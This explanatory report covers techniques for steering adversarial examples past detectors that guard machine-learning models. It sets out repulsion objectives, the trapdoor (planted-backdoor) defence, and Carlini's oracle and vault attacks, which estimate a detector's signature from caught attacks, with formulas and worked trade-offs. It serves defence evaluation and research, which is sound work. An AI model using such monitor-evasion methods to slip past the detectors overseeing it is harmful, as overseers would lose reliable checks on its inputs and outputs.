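# Repulsion from detected attacks: how caught adversarial examples are used to steer new ones past a detector

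## What does it mean to repel an attack from known adversarial examples?

Repulsion is a technique for getting adversarial inputs past the detectors that guard machine-learning models. After a detector catches some inputs that fool the model, the attacker searches for new ones that still fool the model but don't resemble those that were caught. Most of the research deals with image classifiers, with a smaller part on malware filters and language models.

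### How attackers find adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that an image classifier labelled correctly and changed the pixels by amounts a person can hardly see, after which the classifier labelled every one an ostrich. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, even ones trained on different pictures.

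Researchers define a "slight" change by setting a limit, written ε, on the distance between the original image and the altered one. Without a limit, an attacker could swap a cat for a dog, and the new label would be correct. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, and L2 is the straight-line distance. A common limit for small colour images is an L∞ distance of 8/255, which means that no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Other kinds of data have different limits. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) point out in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, that an attacker can add content to a PDF malware file but cannot feasibly remove it.

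Most attacks use gradients to search within the ceiling. A classifier has a loss, a number that grows as its answer gets more wrong. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss fastest. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a fast method that takes one step, moving every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Stronger attacks use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and pulls the image back inside the ceiling whenever it goes outside. Repulsion uses the same loop and changes only the quantity that the attacker maximizes.

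### What a detector measures

A detector runs alongside the classifier, scores how suspicious each input is and flags any input whose score passes a threshold. Some detectors score the pixels, but many score the feature vector, the list of numbers that the network computes for an input at one of its inner layers. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), for instance, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues attached a small second network to the inner layers of an image classifier and trained it to tell genuine images from altered ones.

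A detector can also compare the feature vector with a stored reference, or signature. The usual yardstick is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. If the signature is (3, 4), an input with feature vector (4, 3) has a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, and a detector with a threshold of 0.9 flags it. An input with feature vector (4, −3) has a similarity of 0 and passes. Real feature vectors have hundreds of entries or more, but the calculation is the same.

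The choice of threshold depends on how many false alarms the detector's owner will accept. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) set the threshold so that 95% of harmless calibration images fell below it. The detector then flagged between 5.1% and 5.6% of new harmless images, a share called the false positive rate. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, sets a stricter target of 2%.

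AUC rates a detector over all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, attacks tend to look less suspicious than harmless inputs. A weak detector can still have a respectable AUC, because much of the AUC comes from false positive rates too high to accept in practice. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector had an AUC of 0.79 on one set of images when they attacked it directly, but it caught only 39% of the attacks at a 5% false positive rate and 22% at 1%.

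### What the attacker knows

How well a detector works depends heavily on what the attacker knows about it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) separates three cases. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know the detector exists and attacks only the classifier. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its owner trained it, but has no copy. This attacker can train a substitute on similar data, attack it, and hope the resulting examples also evade the real detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector and all its parameters. This is the white-box setting. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack.

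A caught example gives the attacker evidence about the detector's behaviour, even if the attacker can't see how the detector works. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics (2023)* describes an attacker who learns only whether each adversarial image was caught. This attacker treats the classifier and detector as a single system with one extra output, "detected", and keeps altering a caught image to try to make the system give a wrong label instead. In the paper's tests, this got 16.5% of 1,700 caught images past the detector the paper proposes, and 25.7% past an older detector. The 2026 attack results below come from attackers with far more access than this.

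### The repulsion objective

An attacker facing a detector has to meet three conditions together. The change must stay within the ceiling, the classifier must get the input wrong, and the detector must not flag it. Repulsion turns the last condition into a penalty for resembling inputs that the detector has already flagged. Write x for the original input, y for its correct label, δ for the change, f for the classifier, h for the function that gives the feature vector, and D for the set of caught examples. In general form the attacker looks for

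$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\;-\;\lambda\,\max_{d\in D}\,\cos\big(h(x+\delta),\,h(d)\big)$$

L is the classifier's loss, and raising it pushes the input towards a wrong label. The condition under the first "max" is the ceiling, and the search discards or pulls back any input that exceeds it. The last term, the repulsion term, finds the caught example that the new input most resembles in the network's own features and penalizes that resemblance.

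The weight λ sets how much resembling a caught example lowers a candidate's score. Suppose the only caught example has the feature vector (3, 4) from above, and the search has two candidates. The first is at (4, 3) with a loss of 5, and the second is at (4, −3) with a loss of 3. The second has no penalty, so it scores 3 whatever the weight. With λ at 1, the first scores 5 − 0.96 = 4.04 and ranks first, although the detector would flag it. With λ at 3, it scores only 2.12, so the second ranks first.

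*A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) used the version in which one signature represents the whole set D. It targeted a trapdoor defence, in which the model's owner plants a weakness that attacks tend to converge on, making them easier to detect. Using a single signature simplifies the search and works well when the caught examples all point in roughly the same direction. If they don't, an input can be dissimilar to their average but still similar to one of them. For example, if one caught example points along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), their mean points halfway between them. An input at (1, −1) has a similarity of 0 to that mean but 0.71 to the first caught example.

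Moving a condition into the objective as a weighted penalty is a standard technique called Lagrangian relaxation. Its known drawback is that the input with the best total score may still fail to fool the classifier or to pass the detector. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems (2025)* uses the same technique. It starts from a strict requirement that the file's score on the second detector, which looks for adversarial tampering, stay below a threshold. Because the problem is too hard to solve directly in this form, the requirement is relaxed into a penalty.

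Another weakness of the repulsion objective is that it penalizes similarity to D, while the detector applies its own rule, which may have little to do with D. The detector can still catch an input that is unlike every caught example, for a reason that none of those examples revealed.

### Two meanings of "blind spot"

The attacker hopes to reach a blind spot, a region where inputs fool the classifier and the detector does not flag them. This region depends on both the classifier and the detector, so retraining either one may move it.

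Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, use "blind spot" in a different sense that doesn't involve a detector. Their blind spots are regions far from any training data, containing natural inputs that people recognise easily and the model labels correctly. They measured an input's distance from the training data as its average distance, in feature space, to the nearest few training images. The models they tested had been trained on adversarial examples to resist them (adversarial training), and this resistance weakened with distance. Slightly changing the contrast or background of a handwritten digit was enough to move it into a blind spot, where a small further change fooled the model. They estimated that about half the ordinary test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, were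 already in blind spots.

A blind-spot image in Zhang and colleagues' sense is harmless until someone attacks it, whereas every input in a detector's blind spot is already a successful attack. Szegedy and colleagues used the phrase in a third sense in 2013, for weaknesses of the classifier itself. From here on, "blind spot" means the gap in a detector.

### Following the detector, imitating harmless data, seeking variety

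Several other strategies lead to similar results, and the literature does not always distinguish between them. They differ in what the attacker measures distance from.

An attacker with full access to a detector doesn't need caught examples, because they can differentiate the detector's score and use the gradient to lower it. Metzen and colleagues did this to their own detector in early 2017. They mixed the classifier's gradient with the detector's in varying proportions, and at some mixtures the detector's accuracy dropped to near chance while the classifier got fewer than 30% of images right. When they retrained the detector against such attacks, its accuracy stayed above 70%. This kind of attack is routine in 2026. In *USAD (2026)*, a paper on a detector that classifies whole sets of images, the attack optimises the classifier's summed loss minus the detector's statistic. *GeoDetect (2026)*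 gives the attacker slightly less information. The attacker knows the scoring method and the threshold rule, but must optimise against a different batch of clean reference images from the one the detector will use.

If the detector's score is cosine similarity to a signature and the attacker has that signature, the detector's gradient and the repulsion term are the same. They differ when the attacker has only the caught examples and must guess what the detector measures.

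Imitation instead pulls an attack towards harmless data. Biggio and colleagues added a term of this kind, called mimicry, which rewards an attack for landing where known harmless samples are dense. Without it, a gradient search may wander into regions with no real data, where the classifier's output is close to arbitrary and the attacker cannot be confident of the result. Mimicry keeps the search near real data, but the attack then needs more changes to the input. A repulsion term does not guard against this wandering, because it pushes the attack away from known adversarial examples without directing it towards real data.

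The most developed form of imitation is the Statistical Indistinguishability Attack, or SIA, from Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*. They began from the observation that many detectors assume adversarial and natural images differ statistically inside the network, and set out to make the assumption false. SIA alters a whole batch of images together. It draws "guide sets" of natural images that the classifier puts in the classes the attacker is aiming for, and minimises

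$$\gamma\sum_{i}\mathrm{MMD}_i\big(X_g,\;X_0+\Delta\big)\;+\;\sum_{j}L\big(\hat y(x_j+\Delta_j),\,T_j\big)$$

The second sum is the usual loss, which falls as each altered image approaches its target label T. In the first sum, X_g is a guide set, X_0 + Δ is the altered batch, and MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two sets are. Roughly, it adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity across them, so it approaches zero as the sets mix. The index i runs over every layer of the network.

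When Kaya and colleagues matched the guide sets at only one late layer in their 2022 tests, a detector using that layer went from catching everything to catching almost nothing, but detectors using many earlier layers still flagged the batch 80% to 100% of the time. When they matched every layer at once, 97% of the altered images reached their target label, and detectors given 100 images flagged the batch at most 3% of the time, whichever layer they used. Detectors had needed 50 images or fewer to catch ordinary attacks. Raising the weight γ from 32 to 128 made the batch even harder to detect but cut the success rate to 58%.

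SIA also worked against detectors that judge one image at a time. To catch 95% of attacks, an older detector had to flag 40% of harmless images under an ordinary attack and 95% under SIA, which is no better than guessing. The best detector did recognise the batch 78% of the time when it had 2,000 SIA images to learn from and test on, but few defenders will have that many. Unlike repulsion, which uses examples that a detector caught, SIA uses only natural images as reference points, and these are much easier to get.

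Seeking variety for its own sake is mathematically the closest strategy to repulsion, but it penalises similarity to all earlier examples, not only those that were caught. An attacker who has found a gap in the detector would do better to copy uncaught examples than to avoid them. Variety still has other uses. Metzen and colleagues suggested that attackers might add randomness to make their alterations less regular and so harder for a detector to learn. Defenders who probe their own models value variety because they want to find many different weaknesses.

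### Where the idea came from

Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper made the detector-evading term a standard part of testing a defence. Metzen and colleagues had published a similar method, their mixed gradient, some months earlier, and mimicry is older still. Carlini and Wagner used the term to attack ten detectors from seven papers by other researchers, including the Metzen detector. They tested on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

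Carlini and Wagner used the added term to attack a detector based on density. The detector used the feature vector from the network's last hidden layer and flagged an image if few training images of the same class had feature vectors nearby. Carlini and Wagner first made an ordinary adversarial example, which the detector typically caught. They then continued the search from the caught image with a second penalty for low density, which dropped to zero once the image's density was higher than that of half the training images.

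The choice of term mattered a good deal. One detector ran randomised copies of the network and looked for disagreement. The first attack on it combined the detector's score with the classifier's outputs, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting examples because the scores varied over too wide a range for gradient descent to handle. A later attack instead required many fixed copies of the network to give the same wrong label, and 98% of its examples evaded the detector.

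| What the detector relied on | Result in 2017 (size of change in L2 distance) |
|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Every attack on MNIST succeeded; average change rose from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| A separate network that sorts clean images from altered ones | Every attack on MNIST succeeded; average change 2.31 |
| A subnetwork on the classifier's inner layers | Attack evaded it on CIFAR-10; average change rose from 0.169 to 0.227, still invisible |
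| Unusual weight on directions in which natural images hardly vary | Worked only on MNIST, where border pixels are nearly always zero; attack could avoid those directions |
| A classifier that uses only the main directions of variation | Easier to fool than an ordinary unprotected convolutional network |
| Main directions of variation at inner layers, in a chain of tests | Flagged 92% of harmless MNIST images and 98% of harmless CIFAR-10 images |
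| An MMD test on a whole set of images | Could not tell attacks from clean images, even with 10,000 on CIFAR-10 |
| Density of training images around the feature vector | No use on CIFAR-10; on MNIST, attack evaded it with a change of 3.81, which people start to notice |
| Disagreement between randomised copies of the network | 98% of attacks evaded it; change rose to 3.68 on MNIST and fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10 |
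| Blurring the image first | Attack needed no larger change once it took the blur into account |

Several of these detectors failed against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. The subnetwork had caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, also not designed to evade it, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and flagged 28% of harmless images. They considered the randomised detector the only one that wasn't completely broken.

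Nine years later, the pattern has mostly held. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four detectors with fixed scoring rules on three image datasets, including the detector's score in the attack's objective, and 97% to 100% of the successful attacks got past the detectors. Their own detector, which they had trained against attacks of this kind, let through 51% to 57% when they limited the largest change to any pixel. With an L2 limit and a different attack, it let through 38% to 96%, depending on the dataset. This is a real improvement over the 2017 results, but the detector still misses too many attacks to be relied on alone.

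Carlini and Wagner's density attack started from a caught image, but its penalty drew the search towards training data, so this report treats it as closer to imitation. The designers of the trapdoor defence tested it with an attack whose penalty pushes away from its signature, but failed to break it. In 2020 Carlini broke the defence with the same formula, and wrote that he could not explain why their attempt had failed. He also showed that an attacker without the signature can estimate it by averaging the feature vectors of adversarial examples made in the ordinary way.

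## How can caught examples reveal what a detector looks for?

Carlini could estimate the signature because the trapdoor defence catches ordinary attacks by making them resemble one another. Anyone who compares a few of these attacks can learn what the detector looks for.

### How the owner plants a trapdoor

By 2020, researchers had proposed many defenses that tried to remove or hide a classifier's weaknesses, but stronger attacks kept beating them. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) instead added a weakness that was easier for an attack to find than the natural ones, and built a detector for inputs that exploit it.

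A trapdoor is a faint pattern that the model's owner ties to one label, t. It covers a small patch of the image. For each pixel in the patch, the owner blends the original value x with the pattern's value p:

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,p$$

The mask ratio m sets how strongly the pattern shows, and it was 0.1 in most tests. At that ratio, a pixel with a value of 100 under a pattern value of 255 becomes 115.5. To protect a single label, Shan and colleagues used a 6-by-6-pixel square in the bottom right corner. To protect every label, they gave each label its own five smaller squares, placed at random and filled with separately drawn random values, so that the network's inner layers would represent the trapdoors differently.

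The owner adds the pattern to a random selection of training images, relabels those images t whatever they show, and trains the network on the mixture. Writing Δ for the change that the pattern makes, the network's training minimises

$$L\big(f(x),\,y\big)\;+\;w\,L\big(f(x+\Delta),\,t\big)$$

The first term keeps the network accurate on ordinary images, the second trains it to output t when the pattern is present, and the weight w balances the two. Security researchers call this a backdoor attack, in which someone tampers with training data so that a hidden trigger makes the model give a chosen answer. Here the model's owner plants the trigger and keeps a record of it.

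The network learns the trapdoor easily. In the 2020 tests, adding the pattern to an image changed the network's answer to t at least 97% of the time, even in a face-recognition network with 1,283 trapdoors. Training took at most 50% longer. The method failed only when the training data had very few patterned images, for example fewer than about 3 for every 100 clean ones in a traffic-sign network.

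Suppose an attacker wants this network to label some image as t. The attacker searches for pixel changes that lower the loss for t. Training has made that loss very low for images that contain the pattern, and adding the pattern to any image takes only a small change. So the search tends to settle on changes that affect the network much as the pattern does. Shan and colleagues proved that an input close enough to the trapdoor in feature space will succeed as an attack, but they did not prove that every successful attack must be close to it.

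### The signature and the threshold

The detector ignores the pixels and looks at the feature vector from the layer just before the network's final output. To get the signature s for label t, the owner adds the pattern to many images of other classes and averages the results:

$$s=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[h(x+\Delta)\big]$$

Averaging cancels most of what is particular to each image, such as the dog in one or the lorry in another, and leaves mainly the effect of the pattern.

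The network first classifies each new input. The detector then computes the cosine similarity between the input's feature vector and the signature for the predicted label. Each input therefore needs only one comparison, even with 1,283 trapdoors.

The owner sets the threshold by measuring how similar harmless images are to the patterned ones and picking the percentile that gives the false positive rate they want. The owner needs no real attacks to build the detector. This is an advantage over detectors trained on example attacks, which may fail on attacks unlike those examples.

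### Results against attackers who don't know about it

Shan and colleagues tested the defence with six standard attack methods. These included the one-step gradient method, PGD, an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest change that fools the model, and a method that estimates its direction from random trial steps instead of computing gradients. Without the detector, nearly all of these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The table gives the results with a trapdoor for every label.

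| Dataset | What the network recognises | Accuracy without trapdoors | Accuracy with trapdoors | Attacks detected at a 5% false positive rate, by method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 handwritten digits | 99.2% | 98.6% | 94.1% to 100% |
| GTSRB | 43 traffic signs | 97.3% | 96.3% | 95.6% to 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 kinds of object | 87.3% | 86.9% | 94.0% to 100% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 people | 99.4% | 98.8% | 94.8% to 100% |

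At a stricter false positive rate of 2%, the lowest detection rate was 88.3%. On each dataset, the trapdoor detector did better on average than the three older detectors in the comparison.

Shan and colleagues also measured the same similarities in networks without trapdoors, where adversarial images were no closer to the patterned images than harmless images were. So the resemblance among attacks comes from the trapdoor.

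Shan and colleagues also varied the "confidence" setting of the Carlini and Wagner attack, which controls how strongly the network must favor the wrong answer. Raising it is a well-known way to get past detectors. One older detector caught fewer than 2% of attacks at a setting of 50. The trapdoor detector caught 97% to 100% at settings from 0 to 100, and every attack above 80. Shan and colleagues think that more confident attacks are less likely to get stuck in a small natural weakness and more likely to reach the trapdoor. If they are right, making an ordinary attack stronger makes it a better example of what the detector is built to detect.

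All of these attackers treated the network as undefended. The results say little about anyone who knows that it has trapdoors.

### Attempts to remove the trapdoor

Shan and colleagues tried several versions of an attack in which an informed attacker removes the trapdoor, computes adversarial examples on the cleaned network, and uses them on the real one. None of the versions worked, even though adversarial examples often transfer between networks trained on similar data.

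In one version, the attacker prunes neurons that seem to do little, hoping to remove the trapdoor. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by more than 32 percentage points, and fewer than 5% of the resulting attacks worked on the original network. In another, the attacker cannot see inside the network and trains a substitute on its outputs. The substitute also learned the trapdoors, and the detector caught more than 95% of the attacks computed on it.

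A stronger attacker knows the exact pattern and retrains the network to ignore it. This retraining cut the pattern's success rate from 99% to about 2%. The detector caught only 7.4% of adversarial examples computed on the cleaned traffic-sign network, but attacks from cleaned networks fooled the original ones at most 6.7% of the time. Even attacks computed on the network from before the owner planted any pattern transferred at most 3% of the time, which surprised Shan and colleagues. They suspect that a trapdoored network has to learn extra distributions of images that a clean one doesn't, and that this changes it too much for attacks to transfer.

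An attacker therefore has to work on the trapdoored network itself, where an ordinary search runs into the trapdoor. Taking smaller steps or requiring larger changes to the image didn't help much, and neither provides any information about where the trapdoor is.

### The oracle attack

Carlini's attacks provide that information. After a conference accepted Shan and colleagues' paper, Carlini offered to test their defence, and the final version describes two of his attacks.

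The oracle attack assumes that the attacker has the network and knows the trapdoor pattern exactly. The attacker can then compute the signature as the owner did, by adding the pattern to some images, running them through the network and averaging the feature vectors at whichever layer the detector uses. They add a repulsion term based on this signature, with a suitable weight, to their search for an adversarial example. Carlini later improved the search by keeping steps that fool the classifier at right angles to the direction that affects detection. This took the detector's AUC on his test far below chance.

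Knowing the pattern was very useful for getting around the trapdoor on the real network. The same knowledge had not helped the attacker who retrained the network to remove the trapdoor, because the cleaned network was too different from the real one.

Shan and colleagues ran the oracle attack on MNIST with all labels defended. The base version of the defense used one trapdoor per label and a signature built from all the neurons in the layer. Nearly 90% of the attacks against it fooled the classifier and passed the detector. The detector had caught at least 94.1% of ordinary attacks on the same dataset.

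Each point on their charts comes from 50 attacks, ten on each of five separately trained networks. If 45 of the 50 succeeded, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 79% to 96%, and it should be somewhat wider because attacks on the same network are not independent. The break is not in doubt, but the sample is too small for fine comparisons. The attacks also used a lot of computation by research standards, since each ran for 10,000 optimisation steps instead of stopping when the search seemed to have converged. Shan and colleagues considered that reasonable for a real attacker and did not count the extra computation as a defence.

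A defender might still object that no real attacker would know the pattern. Shan and colleagues had assumed from the start that attackers could have access to the network but not to the training data or the detector, and that an owner whose secret leaked could replace both the trapdoor and the detector. Under those assumptions, the oracle attack is a worst case.

### The vault attack

Carlini's other attack gets by without the pattern. Shan and colleagues call it the vault attack. The attacker takes a number of images and makes an ordinary adversarial example from each, with no attempt to avoid detection. They run these examples through the network, read off the feature vectors and average them:

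$$\hat{s}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i+\delta_i)$$

Here δᵢ is the change that the ordinary attack made to image i. The attacker then runs the oracle attack with the estimate ŝ in place of the true signature s. Carlini justifies this substitution by the defence's own premise that ordinary adversarial examples have feature vectors close to the signature. If so, their average should be close to it too.

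Averaging attacks can recover a signature that no single attack matches exactly. Suppose the signature is (3, 4), and two ordinary attacks have feature vectors (1, 5) and (5, 3). Their similarities to the signature are 0.90 and 0.93. They differ from it by equal amounts in opposite directions, so their mean is exactly (3, 4).

Errors never cancel that neatly in practice, but with hundreds of dimensions they can cancel quite well. Assume that every ordinary attack has a similarity c to the signature, and that the attacks deviate from it in unrelated directions, at right angles to one another. After scaling all the vectors to the same length, the average of n of them has a similarity to the signature of

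$$\cos(\hat{s},s)=\frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2+(1-c^2)/n}}$$

When c is 0.8, a single attack points about 37 degrees away from the signature. The average of 25 attacks has a similarity of 0.99 to the signature and points less than 9 degrees away from it.

The attacker doesn't need a more precise estimate than that, because the adversarial example's similarity to the true signature only has to fall below the detector's threshold. If the search finds an example at right angles to the estimate, and the estimate is off by 37 degrees, the example is at least 53 degrees from the true signature, so their similarity is at most 0.60. If the estimate is off by 9 degrees, the similarity is at most 0.16. Whether 0.60 is low enough depends on the threshold, but a detector with a threshold of 0.16 would probably flag a lot of harmless images.

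These figures assume that the errors are unrelated. If the attack method leaves some mark on every feature vector, averaging does not remove it, and the estimate is off by that amount no matter how many examples the attacker makes. But this error is limited. If every vector in the sample has a similarity to the signature above the detector's threshold, and the vectors are scaled to equal length, their average must be above the threshold too. The detector would therefore flag any estimate made entirely from examples it would catch.

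### Why the owner can't easily stop the leak

The detector works to the extent that ordinary attacks on a label all end up near one direction in feature space. This clustering also lets an attacker estimate that direction by averaging the attacks. An owner who trains the trapdoor in more thoroughly therefore gets a better detector but also gives the attacker a less noisy sample to average.

Caught examples would reveal less about the detector's signature if attacks had less similar feature vectors, but a single signature would then miss some attacks. Carlini considers an extreme case in which an attacker can find two adversarial examples for the same image with perpendicular feature vectors, and uses one at random. He concludes that the detector can't catch more than half of these attacks. This is true for any signature if the detector's similarity threshold is above 0.71. With a lower threshold,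 the detector could in principle flag both examples, because a signature halfway between two perpendicular vectors has a similarity of 0.71 to each.

Keeping the detector secret doesn't help much either. The signature is a property of the network, which Shan and colleagues' attacker has, although they treated the signature as something the owner could keep secret. Replacing the trapdoor requires retraining the network, and an attacker who obtains the new version can then make and average a new set of ordinary attacks.

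### Caught, or only likely to be caught

The vault attacker never submits anything to the detector, so the set D in the repulsion objective described earlier no longer contains examples that have actually been caught. It contains examples the attacker has good reason to think the detector would flag, because the defence's own published results show that it catches at least 94% of ordinary attacks. If any of the remaining 6% get into the sample, they pull the average off a little, but 94 good vectors out of 100 normally outweigh them.

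A defender may be unable to spot an attacker during preparation, because the attacker does all of this work on their own copy of the network. The first input the detector receives may be the finished attack.

The vault attack requires the attacker to read the network's inner layers, because the estimate is an average of feature vectors. The attacker must also know or guess which layer the detector uses, though this may not be hard. In the traffic-sign network, Shan and colleagues found that signatures from any layer after the first two detected over 96% of attacks made by the Carlini and Wagner method, so most layers carry a usable signature of the trapdoor. When every label has a trapdoor, the attacker needs a separate estimate for each target label, because the detector uses a different signature for each.

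An attacker who can only send inputs and see answers may have plenty of caught examples, but can't compute the feature vectors that would show what those examples share. The attacker can read the inner layers of a substitute network, which does inherit the trapdoors. Shan and colleagues used substitutes only for ordinary attacks, so their results don't show whether an attacker could estimate a signature inside the substitute, avoid it there, and have the attack carry over to the original network.

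In *Feature-Indistinguishable Attack to Circumvent Trapdoor-Enabled Defense* (2021), He, Zhu and colleagues did use the detector's verdicts. They first sent adversarial examples to a trapdoor detector and kept the ones it flagged. The final attack pushed a new example's feature vector away from those of the flagged examples, pulled it towards the average for harmless images of the target class, and constrained it to stay within the normal spread of such images. They report that this got past the trapdoor defence in a range of configurations. Because the attack combines repulsion with imitation, its success is weaker evidence for repulsion than that of Carlini's attacks, which had no pull towards harmless data.

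Real verdicts are more useful when the attacker knows less about the detector. They show which examples it flags, even if the attacker has no theory of how it works. The vault attack, by contrast, requires the attacker to know that the defence uses trapdoors and that trapdoors make attacks similar to one another. Against a detector of unknown design, averaging ordinary attacks might give a direction unrelated to how the detector scores inputs.

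### How well the estimate worked

Shan and colleagues tested the vault attack on MNIST the same way as the oracle attack, with five networks and ten attacks on each for every point. They write that both attacks "effectively break" the base version of the defence. The detector caught more vault attacks than oracle attacks, which the researchers attribute to errors in the signature that the vault attacker must estimate without knowing the pattern. They add that more effort could probably reduce those errors.

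A test on another dataset supports this. Carlini (2020) attacked the defence using code that Shan and colleagues had shared with him, which handled only CIFAR images. *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* shows his whole session, about two and a half hours from first opening the code to the final break. Before trying anything new, he ran an ordinary attack and checked that he got the detection results in their paper, which rules out that he had broken a faulty copy of the defence. He writes that the defence also fails when the attacker has to estimate the signature, but he gives no separate figure for that version, so the measured fall in AUC applies only to the attack with the true signature.

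Estimation gets harder when a label has several trapdoors, because ordinary attacks on the label may then fall into several groups that a single average represents badly. The vault attack therefore clusters the examples by the similarity of their feature vectors and estimates one signature for each cluster. The search then has to avoid all of the estimates at once. Shan and colleagues told the attacker exactly how many trapdoors each label had. A real attacker would have to infer the number from the examples, and a wrong count could merge two signatures or leave one out. The final version of their paper tests extra trapdoors and signatures built from randomly selected neurons as possible remedies.

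Work on text classifiers suggests that the number of trapdoors can matter more for text than it did for digits. DARCY, a 2021 defence, plants words as trapdoors to catch attacks that add a short string of words to any input. Peng, He and colleagues (2024) report in *Bypassing DARCY Defense* that earlier attackers tried to avoid the trapdoors by skipping the most effective words, or by reverse-engineering the trapdoors and using them to build a substitute detector. Both approaches failed once the owner had planted more than about five trapdoors. Peng and colleagues' own attack got past DARCY by imitating the features of harmless text, which doesn't require knowing where the trapdoors are.

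## How is avoiding detection balanced against fooling the classifier?

An attacker who knows a trapdoor's signature, or has a good estimate of it, still has to fool the classifier while avoiding detection. The attacker has to do both within the same small limit on changes to the input, and progress on one can undo progress on the other.

### How much room the attacker has

The example that follows is illustrative, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short. Suppose a network has only two features, and an attack changes them by h = (h₁, h₂). The network gives the wrong label once the change reaches the line

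$$h_1+0.6\,h_2=1$$

and the length of h can be at most 1. The signature is (1, 0), and the detector flags any change whose cosine similarity to it is above 0.8. To keep things simple, the original image contributes nothing to the feature vector, so the detector compares h itself with the signature.

The first feature does more than the second to fool the classifier, and it is also the one the detector checks. A trapdoor is meant to produce this overlap. The shortest route to the line has direction (1, 0.6) and length 1/√1.36, or 0.857. Its similarity to the signature is also 0.857, so the detector flags it.

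The attacker can turn away from the signature until the similarity is exactly 0.8. In that direction, (0.8, 0.6), each unit of length adds 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.16 towards the required 1, so the attack needs a length of 1/1.16, or 0.862. This is about half a percent longer than the shortest route. Turning to a right angle requires a much longer attack because only the second feature then helps. The length needed is 1/0.6, or 1.667, which is well over the limit.

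| Similarity to the signature | Length needed to fool the classifier | Within the limit of 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.857 (shortest route) | 0.857 | Yes, but flagged at a threshold of 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.862 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.981 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 1.053 | No |
| 0 (right angle) | 1.667 | No |

The attacker does best to steer a new example only far enough from detected attacks to pass the detector. An attack that aims for the lowest possible similarity to them can fail to fool the classifier where one with a less extreme target would have succeeded.

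The defender can also use this table to choose a threshold. If the threshold is lowered from 0.8 to 0.5, the attacker can still barely fool the classifier without being detected. At 0.4 the attacker can't, and the cut-off is about 0.47. But a lower threshold also flags more harmless images, which matters a great deal in deployed defences. The protection also depends on the limit on change. If the attacker could use a length of 1.1, the attack would work again at a threshold of 0.4.

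### The weighted sum

The repulsion objective combines the two aims into one number, the classifier's loss minus λ times the similarity. Carlini's first attack on the trapdoor defence in 2020 used this objective with the true signature. It took 100 steps and changed no colour value by more than 8/255, the defence's original limit. He searched for λ by hand and found 5 too small and 10 too large, so he used 8.

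This cut the detector's AUC to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. According to Carlini, the defence's designers had reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks and 0.76 against their strongest adaptive attack, which could make changes 6.3 times as large.

The weight determines how much a drop in cosine similarity counts relative to a rise in the classifier's loss. The loss in this attack is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label. At a weight of 8, lowering the similarity from 0.9 to 0.1 adds 6.4 to the score, as much as making the correct label about 600 times less likely. The same drop is equivalent to a factor of about 55 at a weight of 5 and about 3,000 at a weight of 10. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, while cosine similarity stays between −1 and 1, so if the weight is too small, the search can keep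 raising its score by making the network more confident in a wrong answer it already gives.

In the two-feature example, the weight λ determines whether the attack works. The attacker always uses the whole allowance of 1 and chooses only the direction, maximizing h₁ + 0.6h₂, which stands in for the classifier's loss, minus λ times the similarity. With λ at 0.1, the best direction has a similarity of 0.83 and the detector flags it. With λ at 0.5, the similarity is 0.64 and the attack works. With λ at 0.8, the similarity falls to 0.32, but h₁ + 0.6h₂ reaches only 0.89 and the classifier still gives the correct label.

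Any weight from 0.2 to 0.68 works in this example. If the defender lowers the threshold to 0.5, the range shrinks to between about 0.65 and 0.68. The attack can still succeed, but an attacker who tries only a few weights will probably miss that range. This matters when judging a defence, since a weighted attack may fail only because it used the wrong weight. The test in *USAD*, for instance, has no adjustable weight, which is equivalent to fixing λ at 1. Whether 1 is a good choice depends on the scales of the two quantities.

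Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues call the underlying failure "perturbation waste" in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021). An attack wastes its allowed perturbation when it fools either the classifier or the detector by a wide margin but fails to fool the other. Carlini was one of the paper's five authors, so its results are not an independent check on his.

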